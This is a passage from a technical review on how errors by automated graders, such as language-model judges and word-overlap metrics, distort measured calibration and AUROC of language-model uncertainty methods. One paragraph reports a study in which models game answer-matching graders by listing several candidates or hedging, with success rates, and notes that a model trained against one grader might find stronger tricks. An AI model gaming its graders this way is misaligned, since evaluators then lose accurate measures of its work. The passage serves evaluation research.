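The last grader, FactForm, accepts a response that matches the reference list. If there is no match, it checks the response against a note based on Wikipedia passages. A language model searches for these passages using only the question, so a wrong answer cannot influence the search. This step lets FactForm accept many right answers that are missing from the list, but it also accepts more wrong ones.

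*Beyond Case Law* found the same strictness in a model that graded legal answers against official ones. The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. In 10.8% of cases, it rejected an answer that people accepted, and in only 0.9% it accepted one that people rejected. Measured accuracy was therefore 62.1% with the model's grades, compared with 72.0% with people's. Giving a model grader a reference answer thus tends to shift its errors from accepting too many answers to rejecting too many.

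A model could also try to pass by giving vague answers or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, but Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) did in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*. They prompted two models to write longer answers, to mention several candidates when unsure, or to put the right answer first and contradict it later. Four other models or copies of the same ones compared the answers with the references. These tactics usually lowered the scores.

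When GPT-4.1 mini wrote and graded the GPQA-Diamond answers, mentioning several candidate answers turned a rejected answer into an accepted one on 3.8% of the non-mathematical questions. When the grader could give partial credit from 0 to 1, the same trick succeeded on 34.9% of them. The second figure is higher partly because Khatore and colleagues counted any increase in the partial score as a success. A bigger problem was that the small grader Gemma 2 2B accepted every answer in some groups of questions, with or without tricks.

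The tricks came from fixed prompts that were not tailored to the grader. A model trained to maximize its score from a particular grader might find more effective tricks.

Comparing an answer with a reference is the wrong approach for some tasks. If the task is to draw a network in which the shortest route between two points has four steps, a program can measure the route. Checking whether the network has the same structure as a reference network is harder, and it would reject other valid solutions. Translations, summaries, proofs and computer programs also have many acceptable forms. A grader can run computer programs on test cases, but needs some other standard for summaries.

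### A third grade for declining to answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of questions that each have a single short answer. A language model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer. A response is "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively, and "not attempted" if it neither fully contains nor contradicts it, as in "I don't know".

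The researchers read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. A separate check suggests that the grader fails by rejecting some correct answers. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader rejected 56 of those answers. Fifteen of the 56 were right, which is a small share of all the right answers but more than a quarter of the rejections.

The third grade separates a model that is wrong from one that declines, but a summary score has to decide what declining is worth. SimpleQA uses an F-score that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With $C$ correct answers, $A$ attempts and $N$ questions, it simplifies to

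$$F = \frac{2C}{A + N}$$

One more guess with a probability $c$ of being right adds $2c$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected score whenever $c > F/2$. GPT-4o has an F-score of 0.384, so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would raise its expected score.

Wei and colleagues therefore also suggest subtracting a penalty $p$ for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the probability $c$ that the guess is right exceeds $p/(1+p)$, which is 50% for $p = 1$ and 90% for $p = 9$. The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. GPT-4o was right on 38.2% of the questions and wrong on 60.8%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 28.9% and wrong on 36.1%. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, but with a penalty of 1 it scores −22.6 points and Claude scores −7.2.

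In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the SimpleQA benchmark to 1,000 questions and revised the grading. To find weaknesses in the old grader, they ran it ten times on each response with a lot of randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Many contained extra information, approximate numbers or a refusal worded as an explanation.

Under the new instructions, the grader considers only the direct answer and ignores extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted. Each numeric reference answer now has its own acceptable range. For the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the reference is 8,282, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still have to be exact. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on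 the same questions.

Studies in 2026 still use the three grades, but with different rules. The earlier answer "July 1969, when Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins walked on the Moon" is right about the date and wrong about Collins. It is correct under Haas and colleagues' rules but incorrect under those of *Cortex* (2026), which fail any answer that adds a false claim.

Hedged answers have the same problem. Haas and colleagues grade "Either July 1969 or July 1970, I'm not sure" as not attempted. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even random guesses as attempts and tells the grader to ignore expressions of doubt. It accepts answers that "cover" the correct one, so the grader must decide whether naming two dates is enough.

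Anyone testing calibration must also decide how to score questions that the model declines. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, or 19.2% of the total. A confidence of 54% would be calibrated for the attempted questions, but it would look 35 points too high if the tester also assigned it to the declined questions and marked them wrong.

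### Rubrics and long answers

Long answers often have no single reference answer, so testers may give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. For the 150-word account of the Moon landing discussed earlier, a rubric might include one point for the date, one for the landing site and two for explaining why Armstrong took over the steering. The account would get two of four points. Its false claim that the astronauts spent five hours outside would not lower its score, because no criterion covers it.

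Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested rubrics and references on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. Most earlier tests of model graders used outputs of a few hundred tokens. In one task, the grader decides whether the final answer of a long analysis is correct. In another, its scores must match experts' preferences between research reports. The table shows the percentage of judgments that agreed with the experts.

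| Grader | Final answer: no aid | Rubric | Reference | Reports: no aid | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40 | 41 | 80 | 38 | 69 | 62 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53 | 54 | 83 | 55 | 71 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 | 56 | 89 | 59 | 72 | 68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 62 | 60 | 82 | 60 | 71 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71 | 69 | 82 | 47 | 71 | 56 |

For final answers, the reference made a large difference. The rubric made almost none, since general criteria don't include the answer. For the reports, rubrics helped most. But on systematic reviews of medical studies, where graders compared how insightful two texts were, rubrics lowered the agreement of all five models. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither aid is always sufficient.

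Getting consistent scores from repeated grading doesn't show that a rubric works. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites an experiment in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

Length alone does not seem to make answers much harder to grade when the grader knows which fact to check. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) had a model check 500 specified facts, half in short answers and half in long ones. The model judged 92% correctly in the short answers and 94% in the long ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

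*DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared average scores from people and models for whole answers about computer code. The correlation between them fell modestly, from 0.98 for answers of up to 300 words to 0.92 for longer ones. Correlation ignores constant differences, so it could be this high even though the models gave lower scores than people at every length.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found a much larger gap in a small human check. One researcher compared pairs of outputs and chose the better one, without seeing the graders' scores. The check used 50 pairs per dataset in which the researcher had a preference. Somers' D measures each grader's agreement with these choices as the share of pairs the grader ordered the same way minus the share it ordered the opposite way, with ties counting as zero. AlignScore is a small model that estimates whether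 a text is factually consistent with the reference.

| Grader | SciQ (short) | TriviaQA (short) | XSum (news summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Language model | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

With half credit for ties, a D of 0.94 means that the language model chose correctly in 97% of the pairs, while 0.52 means 76%. Stacey and colleagues conclude that correctness is "substantially more challenging" to determine for long-form outputs. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one person and the 95% interval for the language model's D on XSum runs from 0.30 to 0.74. XSum is also a summarization task, so the comparison changes both the length of the answers and the task.

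Their main experiment also suggests that graders measure different things on longer outputs. They trained probes, small networks that predict correctness from a model's internal activations, using labels from either AlignScore or a language model. They tested how well each probe ranked answers by their AlignScore, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On short answers, the two probes scored 0.69 and 0.66. On longer medical answers, the probe trained on AlignScore scored 0.39, while the one trained on the language model's labels scored −0.08.

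## How grading errors distort measured uncertainty

The ten answers from the first section show how much damage a single wrong label can do. Four of the five at 0.9 confidence are right, and three of the five at 0.6, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 and an AUROC of about 0.62. If the grader rejects one of the right answers at 0.9, measured accuracy in the upper group falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The gap there grows from 0.1 to 0.3, and ECE triples:

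$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$$

AUROC also falls. The grader has now marked six answers right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answer marked right has higher confidence in 6 pairs, lower confidence in 6, and equal confidence in 12. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (6 + 12/2)/24 = 0.50, which is chance level.

Other single mistakes have different effects on the same ten answers:

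| The grader's one mistake | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Rejects a right answer at 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Rejects a right answer at 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Accepts the wrong answer at 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Accepts a wrong answer at 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

If the grader accepts the wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence, ECE stays at 0.05, but the upper group looks underconfident instead of overconfident. A grading mistake raises AUROC when it agrees with the confidence score, as when the grader rejects a correct answer the model was unsure about, and lowers it when it contradicts the score. One wrong label matters much less in a larger test, but a grader that is wrong about one answer in ten can still have effects of this size.

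### Lenient and strict graders

In a large group of answers, the effect on measured accuracy depends on two error rates. Let $a$ be the true accuracy, $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and $\beta$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The measured accuracy is

$$q = a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\,\alpha$$

The first term is the share of answers that are right and pass, and the second is the share that are wrong and pass. The strict grader of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* rejected about 15% of right answers ($\beta$ = 0.15) and passed about 3% of wrong ones ($\alpha$ = 0.03). At those rates, a true accuracy of 0.72 becomes a measured accuracy of 0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.03 = 0.62. A calibrated model that stated 72% confidence in every answer would look overconfident by ten percentage points.

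Lenient grading hides overconfidence. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.30. A grader that accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones would measure its accuracy as 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. The measured ECE would then be 0.10, which understates the overconfidence by two thirds. Graders without a reference answer are especially prone to accepting wrong answers.

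Many graders err in both directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its measured accuracy is

$$q = 0.3 + 0.6a$$

The accuracy measured by the grader is too high when the true accuracy is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.6 and the other half 0.9. The grader measures accuracies of 0.66 and 0.84, so the model looks underconfident at 0.6 and overconfident at 0.9, and its ECE is 0.06 instead of zero. The measured overall accuracy is still correct at 0.75, so a tester who checked only that figure would miss the problem.

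### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{q - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders. People label a sample of the answers as correct or incorrect. The tester then calculates how often the grader rejects answers that people labeled correct and how often it accepts answers they labeled incorrect, and puts these two rates into the formula.

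*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, applied the correction to a GPT-5.4 grader that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The grader correctly identified 87.1% of the true matches and 96.8% of the non-matches, so $\alpha$ is 0.032, $\beta$ is 0.129 and the denominator is 0.839. A measured match rate of 5%, about what the study found for some pairs of reviewers, becomes 2%, while a rate of 20% stays at 20%. The lower rate changes more because false matches make up a larger share of it. In a calibration test, these errors are therefore a particular concern in low-confidence groups, where few answers are right.

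The correction also has a statistical cost, because the error rates are themselves estimates. For $n$ graded answers and a human-labelled sample with $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong answers, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy as

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + \dfrac{(1-a)^2\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_0} + \dfrac{a^2\,\beta(1-\beta)}{m_1}}{(1-\alpha-\beta)^2}$$

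Grading more answers shrinks only the first term. With the 30% and 10% error rates, a measured accuracy of 0.70 corrects to 0.67. If 200 randomly chosen answers have human labels, the 95% interval around the corrected value is about ±8 points, however many answers the model grades. Computing accuracy from those 200 labels alone would give about ±6.5 points, so a grader this weak doesn't help. With error rates of 3% and 5%, the interval shrinks to ±3 points, and the grader is well worth using.

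The denominator, $1-\alpha-\beta$, is 1 for a perfect grader. It is 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and then the formula has no solution. When it is just above 0, it greatly magnifies any error in the other numbers. Fiedler (2026) gives an example in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, and the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B.

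| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one model's error rates to correct the other made a wrong result much worse, and the problem was not apparent from the interval. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias but left the interval too wide to be useful.

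PPI++, in the last row, is a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the accuracy $h$ in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by comparing the grader's average on the whole test, $q$, with its average on that sample, $q_h$:

$$a = h + \lambda\,(q - q_h)$$

The factor $\lambda$ is chosen to minimize the variance. With a poor grader it shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. This approach also performed better than the older correction in simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), most clearly with weak graders. In the biology example, this approach got the direction right but tripled the lead. Lee and colleagues point out that it can also be biased if the labelled sample differs from the test set. The older correction avoids this bias as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

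For calibration, the error rates must also be the same at every level of confidence. Consider a calibrated model with half its answers at 0.9 and half at 0.6, and a grader that never accepts a wrong answer. It rejects 5% of the right answers in the upper group and 25% in the lower one, perhaps because unsure answers are wordier. Measured accuracy is 0.855 and 0.45. Over both groups, the grader rejects 13% of the right answers, and correcting with that rate gives

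$$\frac{0.855}{0.87} \approx 0.98, \qquad \frac{0.45}{0.87} \approx 0.52$$

The corrected overall accuracy is 0.75, which matches the true value. But each group's accuracy is now about 8 points off, so the measured ECE is 0.08 for a model whose true ECE is zero. Estimating the error rates separately for each group would solve this, but it multiplies the number of human labels needed by the number of groups. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* identifies error rates that vary with the difficulty of the example as an open problem. This problem especially affects calibration tests, because a good confidence score should be lower on harder examples.

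### What random errors do to AUROC

AUROC compares answers marked right with answers marked wrong, so the useful quantities are different ones. Let $u$ be the share of "right" verdicts that are true, and $v$ the share of "wrong" verdicts that are true. Draw one answer that the grader marked right and one that it marked wrong. There are three cases:

- With probability $uv$, both verdicts are true. The first answer has the higher confidence with probability $A$, the true AUROC.
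- With probability $(1-u)(1-v)$, both verdicts are false. The pair is the wrong way round, and the probability is $1-A$.
- Otherwise, both answers are right or both are wrong. Neither has an advantage, and the probability is ½.

The last case relies on an assumption: among right answers, and likewise among wrong ones, the grader's mistakes must have nothing to do with the confidence score. Adding up the cases, as Santilli and colleagues do in an appendix, and simplifying gives

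$$A_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (u + v - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors therefore pull every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor. As long as $u+v$ is above 1, the best uncertainty method should still have the highest AUROC. Similarly, *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with showing in 2015 that training a classifier to maximize AUROC on corrupted labels leads to the same solution as training it on clean ones. But if the factor is 0.5, the differences between methods are half as large, and detecting them takes roughly four times as many answers.

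Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive a simpler factor for a grader that flips each label with probability $p$:

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-2p)\,A + p$$

This multiplies the distance from 0.5 by $1-2p$, which is 0.8 for 10% flips. The paper's appendix states that the derivation assumes balanced classes, meaning equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In that case $u$ and $v$ both equal $1-p$, and the two formulas agree. When most answers are right, they differ a lot. If 90 out of 100 answers are right, 10% flips turn 9 right answers into "wrong" and 1 wrong answer into "right". The grader then marks 18 answers wrong, but only 9 of them are wrong. So $v$ is 0.5, $u$ is 81/82, and the factor is 0.49 instead of 0.8.

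| True accuracy | $u$ | $v$ | Factor with 10% flips | A true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

High accuracy is common in these tests. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 32B correctly answered 95.9% of the questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. At that accuracy, randomly flipping even 5% of the grades would give a factor of 0.45. An uncertainty method can therefore look worse on an easy test than on a hard one, or worse for a strong model than for a weak one, only because the grader's errors outnumber the few real mistakes.

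In their appendix, Santilli and colleagues call $u$ and $v$ the true positive and true negative rates, which is easy to misread. Those terms normally mean the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader labels correctly. With 10% flips, both shares are 0.9, and putting them into the formula wrongly gives 0.8 whatever the model's accuracy.

In terms of the earlier error rates, the factor is

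$$u + v - 1 = \frac{a(1-a)\,(1-\alpha-\beta)}{q(1-q)}$$

If the errors are unrelated to confidence, a tester who has estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from human labels can also use this to estimate the true AUROC.

### Errors that follow length

A grader's mistakes are often related to the confidence score being evaluated. A mutual bias is a property of the answers that affects both, and length is the clearest example. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers lower confidence, and word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE-L F1 give them lower grades. The grader therefore tends to reject correct answers that also have low confidence, which makes the confidence score look better at predicting correctness than it is.

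A small calculation with 50 short and 50 long answers, 35 of each correct, shows how strong the effect can be. One confidence score depends only on length, giving short answers 0.8 and long ones 0.4. Because length is unrelated to correctness here, the score's true AUROC is 0.50. A second score ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.70. The grader's only errors are rejecting 21 of the 35 correct long answers.

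| Confidence score | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at length | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ignores length | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The grader's mistakes are unrelated to the second score, so they only pull its result towards 0.5. They correlate with the length score and lift its result well above chance, so the useless score ranks above the useful one. The length score also looks better calibrated than it is. Its true ECE is 0.20, because short and long answers are both 70% right. The grader marks only 28% of the long answers correct, which is closer to their stated confidence of 0.4, so the measured ECE falls to 0.11.

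Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They ran eight uncertainty methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters, using four short-answer question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. They scored the same answers with seven graders, ranging from word overlap to language models. For 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B, four people each judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference answer.

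The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the grader, and sequence probability, its length-corrected version and probes shifted most. The researchers also tested answer length, in tokens or characters, as if it were an uncertainty method. Length was competitive with the real methods under word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under graders based on language models. This pattern is expected if the word-overlap and embedding graders share a length bias with the methods, and the human labels support that explanation. Among answers that all four people labeled the same way, ROUGE-L F1 depended strongly on length, while the language-model graders separated right from wrong at any length.

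Some of the grading error came from the choice of threshold. How well ROUGE-L F1 agreed with human graders depended on the threshold, and the best threshold varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were. ROUGE-L recall agreed with human graders best after the language models used as graders.

Length is probably the easiest mutual bias to find. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another. Rare words lower a model's token probabilities and make a match with the reference answer less likely. Writing style could affect both a model grader's judgment and a model's stated confidence. The most worrying case is a model that supplies both the confidence score and the correctness label. If it is confident in a false answer, it may also mark that answer correct, and the test will record a success for the uncertainty method. A reference answer limits this risk because the grader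 then makes fewer mistakes of any kind.

### How much the choice of grader can change

Ielanskyi and colleagues asked how much a researcher could improve an uncertainty method's ranking by choosing a favorable grader. They compared 14 methods on question-answering tests, including two that only measured answer length. They counted how often each method ranked in the top three, first under an average of several model graders and then under the grader and settings that favored it most.

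| Uncertainty method | Top three, averaged graders | Top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity (length-corrected probability) | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |

Of the 14 methods, 13 improved. Picking the best of many results will improve almost anything, so the experiment shows how much researchers could gain by cherry-picking, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so. A researcher can also accidentally choose a grader that makes a method look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that in widely used implementations of two overlap metrics, ROUGE-2 returns zero if either text has fewer than two words, and BLEU does if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in these tests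 have only one or two words, so a correct answer can be marked wrong just because the reference is short.

One remedy is to grade the answers with several language models and prompts, compute the AUROC separately for each grader, and report the average. In a study that used this approach, the standard deviation with a single grader was as high as 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08, as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four graders halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Answers to short questions are cheap to grade, and all the grading for the study cost about $40.

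Averaging AUROCs over several graders reduces their spread but doesn't necessarily bring the result close to the truth. The researchers measured the spread by repeatedly drawing graders at random from a fixed set, a procedure in which an average of four always has half the standard deviation of a single draw. Random grading errors also move AUROC towards 0.5, and averaging doesn't correct this. If each of three graders flips 10% of the labels at random and 90% of the answers are right, each grader's errors multiply the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 0.49, and the average is reduced by the same factor. Letting the three vote on each label before computing a single AUROC would work better. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the factor would rise to 0.79.

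Real graders do not make independent mistakes, though, partly because they all read the same reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their graders disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks which Canadian actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The reference answer is "Sutherland", but the accepted variants are names for the Scottish district of Sutherland, not the actor Donald Sutherland. Another reference answer reads "(Wild) at", apparently a corrupted "wild cat". Voting among graders cannot fix these labels, but looking at where graders disagree is an easy way to find such questions and remove them.

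### Does agreement with people make a grader safe?

Santilli and colleagues recommend model graders for testing uncertainty methods because these graders agree best with people. They advise checking the graders against human labels before using them on a new task. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) examined how often researchers do this. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, for papers from 2020 to March 2026 on uncertainty in generated text. They found 600 papers with a relevant word in the title and kept 67 after reading further.

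| How the 67 papers decided which answers were right | Papers |
|---|---|
| Language model as grader | 26 |
| Word overlap | 19 |
| Exact or approximate match | 14 |
| Similarity of meaning | 11 |
| Could not be identified | 7 |
| People | 6 |

Ilia and Aziz count 61 papers with automated grading, of which only 14 (23%) compared the grader's judgments with people's. Forty papers used AUROC, the most common metric, and 26 reported ECE.

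The researchers then tested the effect of grading errors. Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters each answered 100 TriviaQA questions, 100 ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 100 unambiguous AmbigQA questions, which gave twelve sets of 100 answers. One person graded every answer against the references, and a second person graded two of the sets. Their kappas on those sets were 0.88 and 0.75. The researchers ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC using the human labels, then again using each automated grader's labels.

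The graders were sorted by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the grader accepts. Good graders scored above 0.7, medium ones between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad ones below 0.3. The table shows how much AUROC changed when automated labels replaced human ones, averaged over the twelve sets (eleven for medium graders).

| Uncertainty method, ranked by human labels | AUROC with human labels | Change: good graders | Medium graders | Bad graders |
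|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Worst of seven | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

Under bad graders, the worst method had a higher average AUROC than the best one, 0.70 against 0.65. The most extreme case was P(True) for Llama 8B on ambiguous questions. It was the best method when people graded the answers, with an AUROC of 0.79, but under bad graders it averaged 0.42, which is worse than chance. Good graders also lowered the AUROC of the same model's stated confidence on TriviaQA, from 0.92 to 0.81.

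Some of this is unavoidable, because random errors move all scores towards 0.5 and the best method's score drops the most. The method that ranks first of seven on 100 answers was also probably somewhat lucky, and would lose that advantage with different labels. But random errors would have lowered the worst methods' scores towards 0.5 as well, and those scores rose from 0.58 to 0.70. This suggests a mutual bias. In nine of the twelve sets, the worst method was the entropy of the sampled answers without grouping by meaning. Long answers vary more in wording, which raises this entropy, and strict matching rejects long answers. Length may therefore explain the rise, although Ilia and Aziz did not test this directly.

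More surprisingly, even among good graders, with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking of the uncertainty methods well and others did not. F1 counts mistakes regardless of which answers they affect. In the table of single mistakes at the start of this section, rejecting a right answer gives an F1 of 0.92 whether its confidence was 0.9 or 0.6, but the AUROC is 0.50 when the confidence was 0.9 and 0.71 when it was 0.6.

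Ilia and Aziz plotted each grader's mistakes against confidence. The three best graders for Llama 8B on TriviaQA were GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 8B itself and ROUGE-L with a very low threshold of 0.1, and their F1 scores were similar. ROUGE-L's mistakes seemed to penalize stated confidence more heavily, while GPT-5.4 mini's seemed to penalize the probability of the answer more heavily. The best grader therefore depends on which uncertainty methods a study compares.

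The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found that graders which agree poorly with people produce misleading rankings. Santilli and colleagues also found that the three graders that agreed best with people ranked the methods similarly, but they averaged over four models and four datasets, which evens out many small shifts. Ilia and Aziz looked at each combination of model and dataset separately, with only 100 answers for each. If 70 of those are right, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a few changed labels can reorder methods that are nearly tied. Good graders may produce smaller ranking errors in larger tests, unless the errors come from a mutual bias, which more data will not remove.

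Both studies also tested only short answers, and both had people compare the answers with the references. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators not to use their own knowledge, so mistakes in the references affect the human labels too. Both studies measured AUROC, so there is much less direct evidence about how real graders distort ECE.

Santilli and colleagues' advice is a sensible start for testing an uncertainty method, but counting how often the grader agrees with people is not enough. Ilia and Aziz recommend checking the grader within the uncertainty test itself. A person labels a sample of the answers, and the tester computes every method's AUROC on that sample twice, once with the human labels and once with the grader's. For calibration, the same sample can show whether the grader's two error rates differ between confident and unsure answers. In Ilia and Aziz's experiments,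 a fairly small number of human labels was enough to tell good graders from bad ones. They warn against relying on another paper's validation, because the result depends on the task, the model that wrote the answers and the uncertainty methods being compared.

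## Long reasoning judged by a short final answer

Many studies avoid the grading problem by letting the model reason at length but checking only its conclusion, which is a chosen option or a number. Comparing that with an answer key takes little judgment, so few grading errors affect the calibration results. However, the confidence score and the correctness label then describe only the conclusion, and nobody checks the hundreds of words that led to it.

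### 685,000 responses

Müller and colleagues designed their second experiment this way. They tested twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven datasets, leaving out base models because these could not follow the task well enough. MMLU, ARC, SciQ and GPQA are multiple-choice tests. GSM8K and SVAMP, which contain school arithmetic problems, and SciBench, which contains college science problems, require numerical answers. The researchers treated ARC's easy and hard parts as separate sets and drew 250 questions from each of the resulting eight sets.

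Each model wrote ten responses to every prompt. An arithmetic question had one prompt, and a multiple-choice question had four, one for each option. That makes

$$5 \times 250 \times 4 \times 10 \;+\; 3 \times 250 \times 10 = 57{,}500$$

responses per model, or 690,000 for all twelve. The total is 685,000 because the researchers halved the number for one expensive model on GPQA. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP to 2,403 on GPQA, where the reasoning models averaged 4,194.

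Four uncertainty methods then scored the same stored responses, so a difference between two methods could not have come from differences in the responses.

### Most options are wrong

On the multiple-choice tests, each prompt presented one option and asked the model to work out whether it was correct. A follow-up prompt then extracted the verdict. This removes bias towards certain letters and positions, and stops the model from picking the least bad option.

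It also means that the correctness label now describes a verdict about a single option. Because three of the four options are wrong, a model that rejected every option without reading it would be right 75% of the time.

Suppose a model accepts exactly one option per question, and that option is the right one for a share $a$ of the questions. Then all four verdicts are right. Otherwise two of the four are wrong, because the model has accepted a wrong option and rejected the right one. The share of right verdicts is

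$$a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly therefore gets 80% of the verdicts right. If it repeats the same verdicts in all ten responses, its confidence, measured by agreement, is always 1. It is then overconfident by 40 percentage points when scored by question, but by only 20 when scored by verdict.

### Three scores that failed

To measure stated confidence, the researchers asked the model after each response how likely that response was to be right. Instruction-tuned models used only a few values, most of them high, and the calibration plots show no relation between these values and accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly gpt-oss on GPQA and SciBench.

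P(True) failed for a related reason. It is the probability of a letter, so polarization affects it just as it affects the answer letters in a multiple-choice question. Many models gave scores close to 1 whether the response was right or wrong.

Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, works on single tokens. For each token in the response, it takes the alternatives that the model also considered likely. A language-inference model sorts them into those that would keep the meaning and those that would contradict it. A token gets low confidence if contradicting alternatives were likely. Müller and colleagues multiplied these token confidences to get one score per response. Even if every token had a confidence of 0.99, the products at the average lengths for SVAMP and GPQA would be

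$$0.99^{286} \approx 0.06, \qquad 0.99^{2403} \approx 3 \times 10^{-11}$$

Right and wrong responses therefore both end up near zero. Multiplication also gives a single mistake great weight. If the inference model misclassifies one harmless alternative and a token's value falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the whole response's score falls by a factor of 99. The product also includes grammatical words such as "the", which have little to do with whether the answer is right.

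This result is weaker evidence against token probabilities than it looks. CCP was designed for single claims, and multiplying token confidences penalizes long texts heavily. Müller and colleagues excluded perplexity because it is not normalized, but its reciprocal, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, stays between 0 and 1 at any length. Their experiment therefore does not show how well length-corrected probabilities would have done.

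### Counting agreement

Answer consistency ignores how confident any single response looks. A prompt extracts the final answer from each of the $n$ responses, and the confidence in response $i$ is the share of responses with the same answer:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer}_j = \text{answer}_i]$$

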